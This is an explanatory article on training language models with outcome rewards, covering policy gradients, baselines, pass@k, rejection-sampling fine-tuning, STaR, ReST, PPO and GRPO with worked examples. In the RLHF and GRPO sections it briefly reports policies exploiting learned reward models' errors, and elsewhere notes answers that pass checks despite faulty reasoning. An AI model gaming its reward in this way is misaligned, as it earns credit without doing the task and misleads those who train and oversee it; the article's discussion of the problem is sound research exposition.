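# Training language models to reason with outcome rewards: methods, results in mathematics and expert fields, and the limits of a single score

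## What is an outcome reward, and how can a language model learn from one?

An outcome reward is a single number that a training program gives to a language model's whole response according to its result, usually 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The reasoning before the answer receives no separate reward. During training, the model attempts many problems, a program checks each attempt, and the model is updated to make the successful attempts more probable. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward, is much older than language models. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models, Lambert names OpenAI's o1 (2024) and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 (2025) as the first models trained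 successfully with RLVR. The rest of the industry soon adopted the method.

### The model as a policy

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given a problem x and the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until an end marker comes up. The probability of a whole response y is therefore a product of the probabilities of its tokens, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out:

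π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. Here the situation is the problem, the action is the response, and the policy, written π, is the language model. Its probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, written θ. An attempt is one complete response drawn from the policy, including the reasoning and the final answer. Because the draw is random, attempts at the same problem differ. Some are right and some are wrong, and the model needs this variety to learn.

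The reasoning a model writes out in an attempt is called its chain of thought. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) give the example of a car park that has three cars in it when two more arrive. The model writes short sentences that state the two quantities and add them before it answers "5". Each token depends on the text before it, so later steps can use earlier results. This can make a model much more accurate. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found that a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of a set of school math problems when trained to write out full solutions, compared with 5.2% when trained to output only the answer.

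### From an answer to a reward

The verifier is the program that checks an attempt and assigns the reward. In one of Lambert's examples, the problem is to find the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. The model lists 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, adds them one by one, and puts the result, 77, inside a "boxed" command borrowed from mathematical typesetting. A simple pattern-matching rule extracts 77 from the box. The verifier checks that this matches the answer key and returns a reward of 1.

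Suppose that a second attempt counts 1 as a prime and ends with 78 in the box. The verifier extracts 78, the comparison fails, and the reward is 0. Eight of the nine numbers on that list were right and the addition was faultless, but none of this counts. (A process reward, which scores each step, would register the difference.)

Extracting the final answer is error-prone, and in training each mistake produces a wrong reward. Some verifiers search for a box, others for the phrase "The answer is" or a special tag. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests models, gives no points for an answer in the wrong format, so a model can score below random guessing on a multiple-choice test. Whole numbers are easy to compare, but a formula such as (2 + √2)/4 can be written correctly in several ways. *Skywork-Math* (2024) reported that the choice of extraction rules alone could shift accuracy on one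 competition-mathematics test by up to 5%.

Computer code often has no single right answer to compare with, so the verifier instead runs the program on inputs whose correct outputs are known. It typically gives 1 if the program passes all of these unit tests. This is why the method's name refers to "verifiable rewards". Lambert recalls that the group that coined the term had first planned to say "ground truth rewards", which fits an answer key but not a test that many different programs can pass.

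### Imitation, preference and checking

The older way to teach a model to solve problems is supervised fine-tuning. Trainers collect problems with good written solutions and adjust θ to raise the probability of each token in those solutions. The signal is rich, since every token has a target. But Liu and colleagues point out that high-quality demonstrations take time and money to collect, that a fixed set of them does not adapt, and that many desirable qualities are hard to express as one correct response. Another drawback for reasoning is that the model learns from solutions somebody else wrote and gets no signal about the mistakes in its own.

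Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on people comparing responses, which is often easier than writing a perfect one. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, then learns to assign each response a score r, such that the probability of people preferring response A to response B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. This works for requests such as "explain opportunity cost", where clarity and helpfulness matter and there is no answer key. However, the score is only an estimate of what people like, and Liu and colleagues warn that the language model may exploit the reward model's errors instead of improving.

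Checking an outcome requires only an answer key or a set of tests, not a written solution or a learned judge, so a model can attempt the same problem thousands of times with little human work. However, the feedback is less detailed. A written solution of 500 tokens supplies 500 targets, while a checked attempt of the same length supplies one bit, which records whether it was correct. The method also doesn't work, at least in this basic form, on problems where responses can't be checked automatically.

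### The basic policy gradient

The aim of training is to maximise the expected reward, the average over the training problems and over the attempts that the policy makes at them:

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ]

With rewards of 1 and 0, this quantity is the probability that a single random attempt at a random training problem is correct.

We can differentiate the expected reward J with respect to θ even though we cannot differentiate the verifier, which only checks whether two answers, such as 78 and 77, are equal. For a given problem, the expected reward is the sum, over all possible attempts, of each attempt's probability times its reward. Changing θ changes the probabilities but not the rewards. The gradient of J, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises J fastest, is therefore the sum of each attempt's reward times the gradient of its probability.

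That sum has far too many terms to compute. An identity from calculus, ∇π = π ∇log π, puts the probability π back in front of each term and so turns the sum into an average over attempts drawn from the policy. A sample can estimate an average:

∇J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x) ]

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, samples some attempts, finds for each the parameter change that would raise its log-probability, and moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to the attempt's reward. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the parameter change as a direction and the reward as a measure of how good the action was. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues that REINFORCE suits language models well, because the reward arrives only at the end and the whole response can count as one action.

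The logarithm of a product is a sum, so log π(y | x) is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, and the single reward multiplies all of them. Every token in a correct attempt therefore gets the same multiplier, including the tokens of a mistake that the attempt later corrected. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write the competing methods in a common notation that shows how similar they are. Supervised fine-tuning and REINFORCE share the same formula, but supervised fine-tuning uses text from a fixed dataset and a multiplier of 1 throughout, while REINFORCE takes its text from the policy and its multiplier from the reward.

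### Why subtract a baseline?

A trainer sees only a small sample of attempts, so each update is a noisy estimate of the true gradient. With rewards of 1 and 0, moreover, the wrong attempts have a multiplier of 0 and contribute nothing at all. The standard remedy is to subtract a number b, the baseline, from every reward:

∇J(θ) = E[ (r(x, y) − b) · ∇log π(y | x) ]

The difference r − b, called the advantage, measures how much better the attempt scored than expected. If b lies between 0 and 1, training now makes correct attempts more probable and wrong ones less probable.

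Subtracting b does not change the model's average update, as long as b does not depend on the attempt from which it is subtracted. The probabilities of all possible attempts add up to 1 whatever θ is, so the gradient of their sum is zero. That gradient equals the average of ∇log π, so subtracting b removes b times zero from the average update.

Subtracting a baseline b from the reward can remove noise from the updates without changing their average. Suppose a policy has one adjustable number and two possible answers, one right and one wrong, each with probability 0.5. In the usual parametrisation, ∇log π is +0.5 for the right answer and −0.5 for the wrong one. Without a baseline, a right attempt gives an update of 0.5 and a wrong attempt gives 0, so the average is 0.25. With b = 0.5, a right attempt gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a wrong one gives (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25, so every attempt gives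 the average update.

The average reward, which textbooks tend to treat as the natural baseline, is usually a good choice but not always the best. If the toy policy is right 80% of the time, subtracting the average reward of 0.8 triples the standard deviation of the update, from 0.08 to 0.24, while subtracting 0.2 removes the noise entirely. In general, the best baseline is a weighted average of the rewards that gives more weight to attempts with larger gradients. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) simplifies this for language models by weighting each attempt by its length, which follows if the gradients of different tokens are roughly orthogonal and similar in size. *Back to Basics* recommends a baseline that takes less computation, the running average of all rewards so far in training.

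### pass@k and majority voting

Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single attempt. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) also reported pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves, which can be much higher. One of the paper's models, Codex-S, wrote a working program for 37.7% of the problems on a single attempt, and for 77.5% at least once in 100 attempts.

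Drawing exactly k attempts and looking for a success gives an erratic estimate. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n for each problem (200 in their case), counted the correct ones, c, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over the problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, so the fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain no correct one. With 10 attempts, 3 of them correct, and k = 5, there are 252 possible selections, of which 21 consist of wrong attempts only. The estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The tempting shortcut is to take the observed success rate of 0.3 and compute 1 − 0.7⁵, which gives 0.83. Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut is biased. Its answers are too low on average, because chance errors in the success rate do not cancel once the formula raises them to a power.

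A high pass@k helps a user only if something can pick out the correct attempt. Majority voting does this without an answer key by choosing the most common final answer among many attempts, regardless of their reasoning. In the self-consistency experiments of Wang and colleagues, a vote among 40 attempts raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4%, with no further training. But the most common answer can be wrong. If three of ten attempts are correct, the correct answer wins when the other seven all give different answers, but loses when four of them agree.

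### The tests

Researchers measure progress on sets of questions with checkable answers. Cobbe and colleagues released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. MATH has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, graded in difficulty from 1 to 5. Its answers are written in a standard form so that they can be scored by exact match (*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, 2021). AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong school students run by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA). Students have three hours to answer 15 questions, and each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

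GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), it contains 198 four-way multiple-choice questions that both expert annotators answered correctly and most skilled non-experts, with access to the web, did not. Blind guessing scores 25%, compared with one in a thousand on AIME, so a correct letter is weaker evidence of sound reasoning than a correct AIME integer. The test also has little room left to measure improvement. On Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard of September 2026, the top three models scored about 95%, less than two questions apart.

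*Humanity's Last Exam* is broader, with 2,500 expert-written questions across dozens of subjects from mathematics to the humanities. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) rejected any question that leading models of the time could already answer, which partly explains the low scores at its release.

FrontierMath contains original problems that typically take a specialist several hours and sometimes days. According to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), a model gets 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. This scoring depends on a correct answer key. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 in the set, so scores from before and after the update are not strictly comparable.

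## How does training only on the successful attempts work?

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) turns an outcome reward into ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Trainers let the model attempt each problem many times, throw away the attempts with wrong answers, and train the model to imitate the rest. The name comes from statistics, where rejection sampling means drawing from a distribution that is easy to sample and discarding the draws that fail a test. A round goes as follows:

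1. Draw a number of attempts at every training problem, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. Check each final answer.
3. Discard the wrong attempts and, in many versions, near-duplicates among the right ones.
4. Fine-tune on the remaining solutions.
5. Optionally, return to step 1 with the new model.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that successful versions of the method have used 10 to 30 or more attempts per problem. Common settings for the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, are between 0.7 and 1.0. Developers use the method widely but seldom publish the details, so there is little other guidance.

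### The same gradient, with weights of 1 and 0

Fine-tuning on the kept attempts raises the sum of their log-probabilities. If π_old is the model that wrote the attempts and r is the reward of 1 or 0, the average update is proportional to

E[ r(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x) ], with y drawn from π_old

When fine-tuning starts from π_old itself, the first step is exactly a basic policy gradient step without a baseline, because discarding an attempt has the same effect as multiplying its gradient by 0. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out this connection in *STaR*, and also where it is only approximate. Trainers take many steps on the same batch, so π moves away from the model that wrote the solutions. Many also restart each round from the original model, so the two methods differ from the first step. Removing duplicates also changes the weight given to each solution.

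*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares this method, which learns only from successes, with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that also learns from failures.

### The expectation-maximisation reading

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, derive the procedure from expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical technique for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. Imagine learning that an attempt succeeded without seeing the attempt. The probability of that success, P(x), is the sum of π(y | x) over all correct attempts y, and the aim is to raise log P(x). This sum is again too long to compute, but for any distribution q that covers only correct attempts,

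log P(x) ≥ −KL(q ‖ π)

where KL measures how far q is from π and is zero if they are identical. The expectation step holds π fixed and picks the q that makes the right-hand side largest. This turns out to be the model's own distribution with the wrong attempts removed and the rest scaled up to total 1. Sampling and discarding failures draws from exactly this q. The maximisation step then holds q fixed and brings π closer to it, which amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the kept attempts.

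Suppose a model solves a problem by a short route 20% of the time, by a longer one 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. Then q, the distribution of its successful attempts, gives the short route a probability of two thirds and the longer one a third. A model that matched q perfectly would never fail on that problem again. Real models fall well short of this because they use the same parameters for every problem and trainers stop early to avoid overfitting. If computing q and fitting the model to it were both exact, a round of training could not lower the average of log P over the training problems, where P is the model's probability of solving a problem. This guarantee does not cover new problems.

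### STaR and rationalisation

Zelikman and colleagues applied the loop to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They put a few worked examples in the prompt, collected one attempt per question by always taking the most probable token, and started each round of fine-tuning from the original GPT-J. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life, GPT-J scored 36.6% with the worked examples alone and 68.8% after the loop. GPT-J fine-tuned to output only the answer scored 60.0%, even though it trained on all the training questions and the loop's final training set covered only about 70% of them.

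The loop stalls once the model stops solving new training problems, because it doesn't train on failed attempts. *STaR* addresses this with rationalisation, which gives the model the correct answer and asks for a justification. For example, one question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. The prompt marks "grocery cart" as correct, and the model writes reasoning that leads to that answer. The training example then leaves out the hint, as if the model had found the answer unaided.

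With rationalisation, CommonsenseQA accuracy reached 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger. Accuracy on two-digit addition rose from under 1% to 32% after one round. On GSM8K, however, rationalisation supplied only 0.5% of the training data and raised accuracy from 10.1% to 10.7%. A model given the answer can also produce steps that lead to it but are wrong. When Singh and colleagues tried rationalisation, it produced many more solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning, and they left it out of their method.

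### Why do distinct solutions matter?

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues named rejection-sampling fine-tuning in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on the human-written solutions in GSM8K, then used them to generate 100 attempts at each training problem. They dropped attempts with a wrong answer or a wrong calculation and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. They then fine-tuned the original models on both the human and generated solutions.

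| Model | GSM8K accuracy, human solutions only | After RFT | Correct attempts per problem | Distinct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.9% | 41.7% | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.0% | 49.1% | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA-33B | 54.6% | 54.5% | 88.7 | 2.78 |

The largest model produced the most correct attempts but did not improve when trained on them. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, saying the model had largely memorised the human solutions and kept repeating them. Two other results support the view that accuracy depends on the variety of solutions. Keeping all the duplicates made the training set far larger but left accuracy about the same. Pooling solutions from several models raised the number of distinct ones to about 13 per problem, and training on them brought LLaMA-7B to 49.3% and improved even LLaMA-33B, to 57.9%.

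"Distinct" is defined loosely, since 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7 count as different. Finding more distinct solutions also takes many more attempts. For LLaMA-7B, increasing the attempts from 3 to 100 raised the number of distinct solutions per problem only from 1.44 to 5.25.

### How many rounds help?

Yuan and colleagues ran a single round of sampling and fine-tuning. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, studied repeated rounds in machine translation, using a reward model instead of a right-or-wrong check. A "Grow" step samples a large batch of translations. Several "Improve" steps then fine-tune on that batch with a rising threshold, for instance keeping translations that score above 0.7, then 0.8, then 0.9. Using each batch more than once saves compute because sampling is the most compute-intensive step.

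The average score on a German-to-English test rose from 70.9 to 77.8 out of 100 after one Grow and four Improve steps, and to 83.1 with a second Grow step. On an in-house English-to-Chinese set, the second Grow step added only 0.8 points. The learned model that did the filtering also produced these scores, so they probably make the method look somewhat better than it is, though human raters also preferred its translations to those of the supervised baseline.

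When rewards are either 1 or 0, every threshold between them keeps the same attempts, so Singh and colleagues used one Improve step per round and called the method ReST-EM. They also restarted each round from the base model, which gave similar results on the programming problems they trained on and better results on a programming test they had not trained on. They tried the method on Google's PaLM 2 models, with 7,500 training problems from MATH and 2,342 introductory programming problems from the APPS collection.

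On MATH, the larger PaLM 2 model scored about 41% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many attempts gave 40.3%, so later rounds seem to help beyond the extra attempts they provide. The margin is small, though, and in another experiment accuracy fell slightly when the number of problems doubled, which the researchers suspected was chance. On APPS, nearly all the gain came in the first round, and the second lowered test accuracy while training accuracy kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the APPS set is about a third the size of the MATH set.

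### Easy problems crowd out hard ones

If a model solves three problems 90%, 50% and 2% of the time, 100 attempts at each will add about 90, 50 and 2 solutions to the training set. The easiest problem supplies 63% of the examples, although the model has little left to learn from it, and the hardest supplies 1.4%. The hardest problem also has a 13% chance of yielding no solutions.

Pooling the attempts causes the bias. The exact expectation step gives every problem equal weight, because q sums to 1 for each problem, whereas pooling weights each problem by its success rate. Weighting by success rate is right for raising the average success rate, but the expectation-maximisation objective is the logarithm of the success rate, so going from 2% to 4% counts as much as going from 45% to 90%.

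A simple remedy is to cap the number of correct solutions kept per problem. Singh and colleagues kept at most 10, which in the example would leave 10, 10 and 2 and raise the hardest problem's share to 9%. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) describes a cap of two for a model that answers questions about weather data, preferring attempts with fewer errors and fewer turns. That cap would give every problem in the example an equal share, but it would discard 136 of the 142 correct solutions. No cap can supply solutions that the model never found.

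Finding correct solutions to hard problems takes more attempts. In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined a popular training set that GPT-3.5 had generated from the MATH problems. It had no correct solution for 51.1% of the problems at the hardest level. That level was the largest in the original set but made up only 10.5% of the generated examples. They built two alternatives of about 590,000 examples each. For the first, they aimed for 40 correct solutions to every problem, and for the second, they included more solutions to problems with higher failure rates. Llama3-8B scored 39.7% on MATH after training on an ordinary set of the same size, 45.3% after training on the first alternative and 46.6% after training on the second.

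To apply the remedy, Tong and colleagues drew about 150 million attempts, which took 160 GPU-days. DeepSeekMath-7B, which had already seen a great deal of mathematics in pre-training, gained less than a point on MATH from either set. Adding one solution for each missing problem to an ordinary set did little to improve performance on hard problems. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a scheme that uses less compute. It gives every problem 2 attempts, then gives 10 more to those still unsolved and 100 to those that remain unsolved after that.

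### What the starting model and the task must provide

Sampling more attempts doesn't help if the model never succeeds. Zelikman and colleagues note that the starting model has to perform above chance, and they could not get the training loop to work with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on addition.

They also warn about tasks with few possible answers. Suppose a model can work out 30 of 100 questions and guesses on the other 70. With five options per question, about 14 guesses will be right, so roughly a third of the kept solutions are lucky guesses. With two options, about 35 guesses will be right, more than the 30 solutions the model worked out. The filter checks only the final answer, so the model is fine-tuned on both kinds of solution.

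Sampling at a higher temperature can produce more correct answers with bad reasoning. This happened in *STaR* at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, and on addition the written working became nonsensical. Yuan and colleagues and Singh and colleagues both sampled at 0.7 with good results, but they used stronger models, and Yuan and colleagues also checked the arithmetic in every step.

Discarding a long failed attempt also wastes the correct steps in it. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) looked at 20 failed attempts by software agents and found that at most 24% of the steps were mistakes. It proposes using a second model to mark the bad steps, then training on the others.

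### Between stages of reinforcement learning

Developers now often use rejection sampling to carry what a model learned in one stage of reinforcement learning into the next. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) describes this pattern in DeepSeek-R1's training, where a round of fine-tuning on the model's own filtered outputs came between two stages of reinforcement learning.

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), Tencent's report on a model for controlling robots, describes such a step. After a first stage of reinforcement learning, the developers drew four attempts at each question from the model. They kept those with a good enough answer and had a language model reject incoherent or repetitive reasoning. They also favoured questions on which the surviving attempts agreed, which partly guards against lucky guesses. About a million examples remained.

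They then fine-tuned the earlier pre-trained model, rather than the reinforcement-learned one, on these examples and on questions with direct answers. Their reasons were that the reinforcement-learned model had become too narrow by the end of its training, and that reinforcement learning is an expensive way to produce reasoning on a large scale. They found one such cycle sufficient, and started a second stage of reinforcement learning from the new model.

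The same step can merge several models into one. *MintAct* (2026), on an agent that operates phones, computers and websites, trained a specialist for each domain with reinforcement learning, then fine-tuned a single model on about 90,000 of the specialists' successful attempts. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), on a recommendation model, collected rare correct attempts and trained on them again, because GRPO makes poor use of them and tends to lose useful behaviour between updates.

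## How does group-relative policy optimisation turn right and wrong answers into an update?

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several attempts at the same problem and compares each one's score with the group average. Training then makes the attempts that beat the average more probable and the others less probable. Failed attempts, which rejection-sampling fine-tuning throws away, also contribute to the update. Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) that needs fewer computing resources. Developers already used PPO widely to train language models.

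### What PPO adds to the basic policy gradient

The basic policy gradient is valid only for attempts sampled from the current policy. Each update changes the policy, so strictly speaking a trainer should then discard the batch and sample a new one, which takes a lot of computation. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) wanted to make several updates from each batch, but warned that repeating the basic step on the same data often changes the policy enough to ruin it.

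PPO corrects for the change with a probability ratio, computed for every token:

ρ = π(token | text so far) / π_old(token | text so far)

Here π_old is the version of the model that generated the batch. If a token had a probability of 0.10 when the batch was generated and has 0.12 now, ρ is 1.2. Multiplying the advantage A by ρ lets us use an old sample in place of a new one. Before the first update, ρ is 1 for every token, and the gradient of ρA equals the basic policy gradient.

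Maximising ρA without any restraint would push ρ far from 1. PPO therefore maximises a clipped version:

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) A )

The clip function limits the ratio to the range from 1−ε to 1+ε. With ε = 0.2, the objective stops increasing once the example token's probability rises above 0.12 if the advantage is positive, or falls below 0.08 if it is negative. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms matters when the ratio has moved in the wrong direction. If the advantage is positive but the probability has dropped to 0.05, the unclipped term is smaller, so the gradient still raises the probability.

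*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that clipping limits the incentive to move the ratio ρ but does not bound the ratio itself. All tokens share the same parameters, so updates for other tokens can still move a token's ρ out of the range.

Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the method on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping, the average was −0.39, mainly because of a very low score on one task. Their networks had only two hidden layers of 64 units, so the best ε for a language model may be very different. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used an ε of 10 in its first reinforcement learning stage. A token could become 11 times as probable before clipping took effect, and the lower limit of −9 never applied, because a ratio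 of probabilities cannot be negative. The developers found that smaller values cut off the gradient for many tokens and made the model worse, while larger ones could make training unstable.

### Why is a value model costly and hard to train?

PPO also trains a value model, a second network that predicts the final reward r from an unfinished attempt. Its prediction V serves as a baseline that changes from token to token. In the simplest setting, a token's advantage is r − V, where V is the prediction just before that token.

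Suppose V is 0.3 at the start of a problem, rises to 0.6 after a clever substitution, and falls to 0.1 after an arithmetic slip. The attempt ends with a wrong answer and a reward of 0. The tokens of the substitution get an advantage of −0.3, those of the slip −0.6, and all later tokens about −0.1. An accurate value model would therefore penalise the slip most, even though the reward arrives only at the end.

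A value model takes a lot of memory and compute. Shao and colleagues note that it is typically about as large as the policy, and the two have to be trained together. Lambert counts it as the fourth model in a PPO setup for RLHF, after the policy, the reward model and a frozen reference copy of the policy.

It is also hard to train, because the only evidence about thousands of intermediate positions is one reward at the end. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that long reasoning makes the prediction harder. A model that often revises its work may later contradict what it wrote early on, so a partial attempt reveals little about the final answer.

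Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO*, plotted a value model's predictions over the course of correct and incorrect attempts, and the predictions for the two differed only near the end. As a result, early tokens all get roughly the same advantage, whatever they contribute, and the last tokens of a correct attempt get almost none. The plots cover only a sample of attempts and one value model, but they are consistent with the explanation in *DeepSeek-R1*.

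Whether a value model makes the trained policy worse is less clear. DeepSeek's developers compared PPO and GRPO on MATH with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse when λ, which controls how PPO combines value predictions from different positions, was set to a common default of 0.95. Raising λ to 1, which gives the simple r − V above, brought PPO close to GRPO. Wang and colleagues also set λ to 1, but their 1.5-billion-parameter model ended slightly below its starting score, while a 7-billion-parameter model improved. PPO can therefore work on reasoning tasks, but it needs more memory and more tuning than GRPO.

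### The mean of a group as the baseline

GRPO drops the value model and estimates the baseline by sampling. For a problem x, it draws a group of G attempts y_1 to y_G from π_old, obtains their rewards r_1 to r_G, and computes

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Every token in attempt i gets the same advantage A_i. The objective that training maximises is

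J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t { min( ρ_i,t A_i, clip(ρ_i,t, 1−ε, 1+ε) A_i ) − β D_i,t } ]

- E is the average over training problems and over groups of attempts drawn from π_old.
- Σ_i adds up the G attempts, and 1/G turns the sum into an average.
- Σ_t adds up the tokens of attempt i, and |y_i| is their number.
- ρ_i,t is the probability ratio for token t of attempt i, as in PPO.
- ε sets the clipping range.
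- D_i,t estimates how far the policy has moved from a reference model π_ref at that token, and β sets the strength of this KL penalty.

Several later variants change the division by length or by the standard deviation.

The KL estimate uses the ratio u = π_ref / π of the two models' probabilities for the sampled token:

D = u − log u − 1

The quantity −log u has the right average, since the KL divergence is the average of −log u over tokens drawn from π. But it is negative for any token to which the reference model gives a higher probability than the policy does. Adding u − 1 ensures that the result is never negative, and it leaves the average unchanged. This is because the average of u over tokens drawn from π is the sum of π × π_ref/π. That equals the sum of the reference probabilities, which is 1, so u − 1 averages zero. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the reference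 gives it 0.1, u is 0.5 and D is 0.19. With the two probabilities swapped, D is 0.31, while −log u is −0.69. Once the policy has moved away from π_old within a batch, the tokens no longer come from π, so the estimate is only approximate.

Shao and colleagues show that, in the gradient, the penalty adds β(u − 1) to each token's advantage. With their β of 0.04, this reduces the advantage by 0.02 for a token that has become twice as probable as under the reference model. Advantages are often around 1 in size, so the effect is small, though it applies at every update. PPO implementations for language models usually subtract the penalty from each token's reward instead. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that this penalises the total over the whole response and so may discourage long reasoning.

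The two DeepSeek projects used the algorithm differently. Shao and colleagues scored attempts with a learned reward model and sampled 64 attempts per question. They made only one update per batch, so ρ was still 1 when they computed the gradient and clipping had no effect. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone and scored its attempts with rules that gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning inside the required tags. The developers avoided learned reward models for reasoning because they had seen policies exploit them in large training runs. They sampled 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per step, lowered β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

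Rules that return 1 or 0 produce many ties, but a learned reward model rarely gives two attempts exactly the same score, so nearly every group it scores produces an update. If half the group scores 0.71 and the other half 0.72, dividing by the standard deviation still gives advantages of −1 and +1, although the difference may be meaningless.

### Eight attempts at one problem

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25, so the correct attempts are 0.75 above the mean and the wrong ones are 0.25 below it. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives an advantage of +1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one.

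| Correct attempts out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

The advantages in a group always add up to zero. With two correct attempts out of eight, the two advantages of 1.73 cancel the six of −0.58. When all eight rewards are equal, the formula gives 0/0, and standard implementations set the advantages to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) describes. Only the KL penalty, if there is one, then affects the policy, according to *ExTra* (2026).

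The general form follows in the same way. If a share p of the attempts is correct, the mean reward is p and the variance is p(1−p)² + (1−p)p², which simplifies to p(1−p). Hence

A(correct) = (1−p) / √(p(1−p)) = √((1−p)/p)

A(wrong) = −p / √(p(1−p)) = −√(p/(1−p))

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives these values with p as the policy's true probability of success. On a problem the policy usually fails, training strongly reinforces the rare success and penalises each failure only a little. The rare failure gets the large weight on a problem the policy usually solves.

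*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows that the same formulas hold for a finite group if p is the observed share of correct attempts. The difference between the observed share and the true success rate matters on hard problems. At a true success rate of 1%, the formula gives a correct attempt an advantage of 9.9. But in a group of 16, the smallest nonzero share is 1/16, so a single correct attempt gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.9.

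### How much does each problem count?

A large advantage for one attempt does not mean that the problem has a large influence on the update. Leaving aside clipping, the KL penalty and the division by length, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that the update from one problem equals

std(r) × (average gradient of the correct attempts − average gradient of the wrong attempts)

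where each gradient is that of an attempt's log-probability. The factor std(r) is 0.5 when half the attempts are correct, 0.43 for two out of eight and 0.33 for one out of eight. GRPO therefore gives most weight to problems that the policy solves about half the time.

When groups are large, dividing by the standard deviation makes training maximise the average of 2 arcsin(√p), a result that *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) credits to Davis and Recht. If the division were left out, the factor would be the variance, p(1−p), and training would maximise the average success rate.

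The slope of this function, 1/√(p(1−p)), is the weight given to a small gain in a problem's success rate. When training maximises the plain average, this weight is 1 for every problem. Here it is 7.1 at a success rate of 2%, 2 at 50% and 3.3 at 90%. For the logarithm of the success rate, the objective in the expectation-maximisation reading of rejection sampling, the weights are 50, 2 and 1.1. GRPO thus favours hard problems much less than the logarithm does, and it also gives extra weight to further gains on nearly solved problems.

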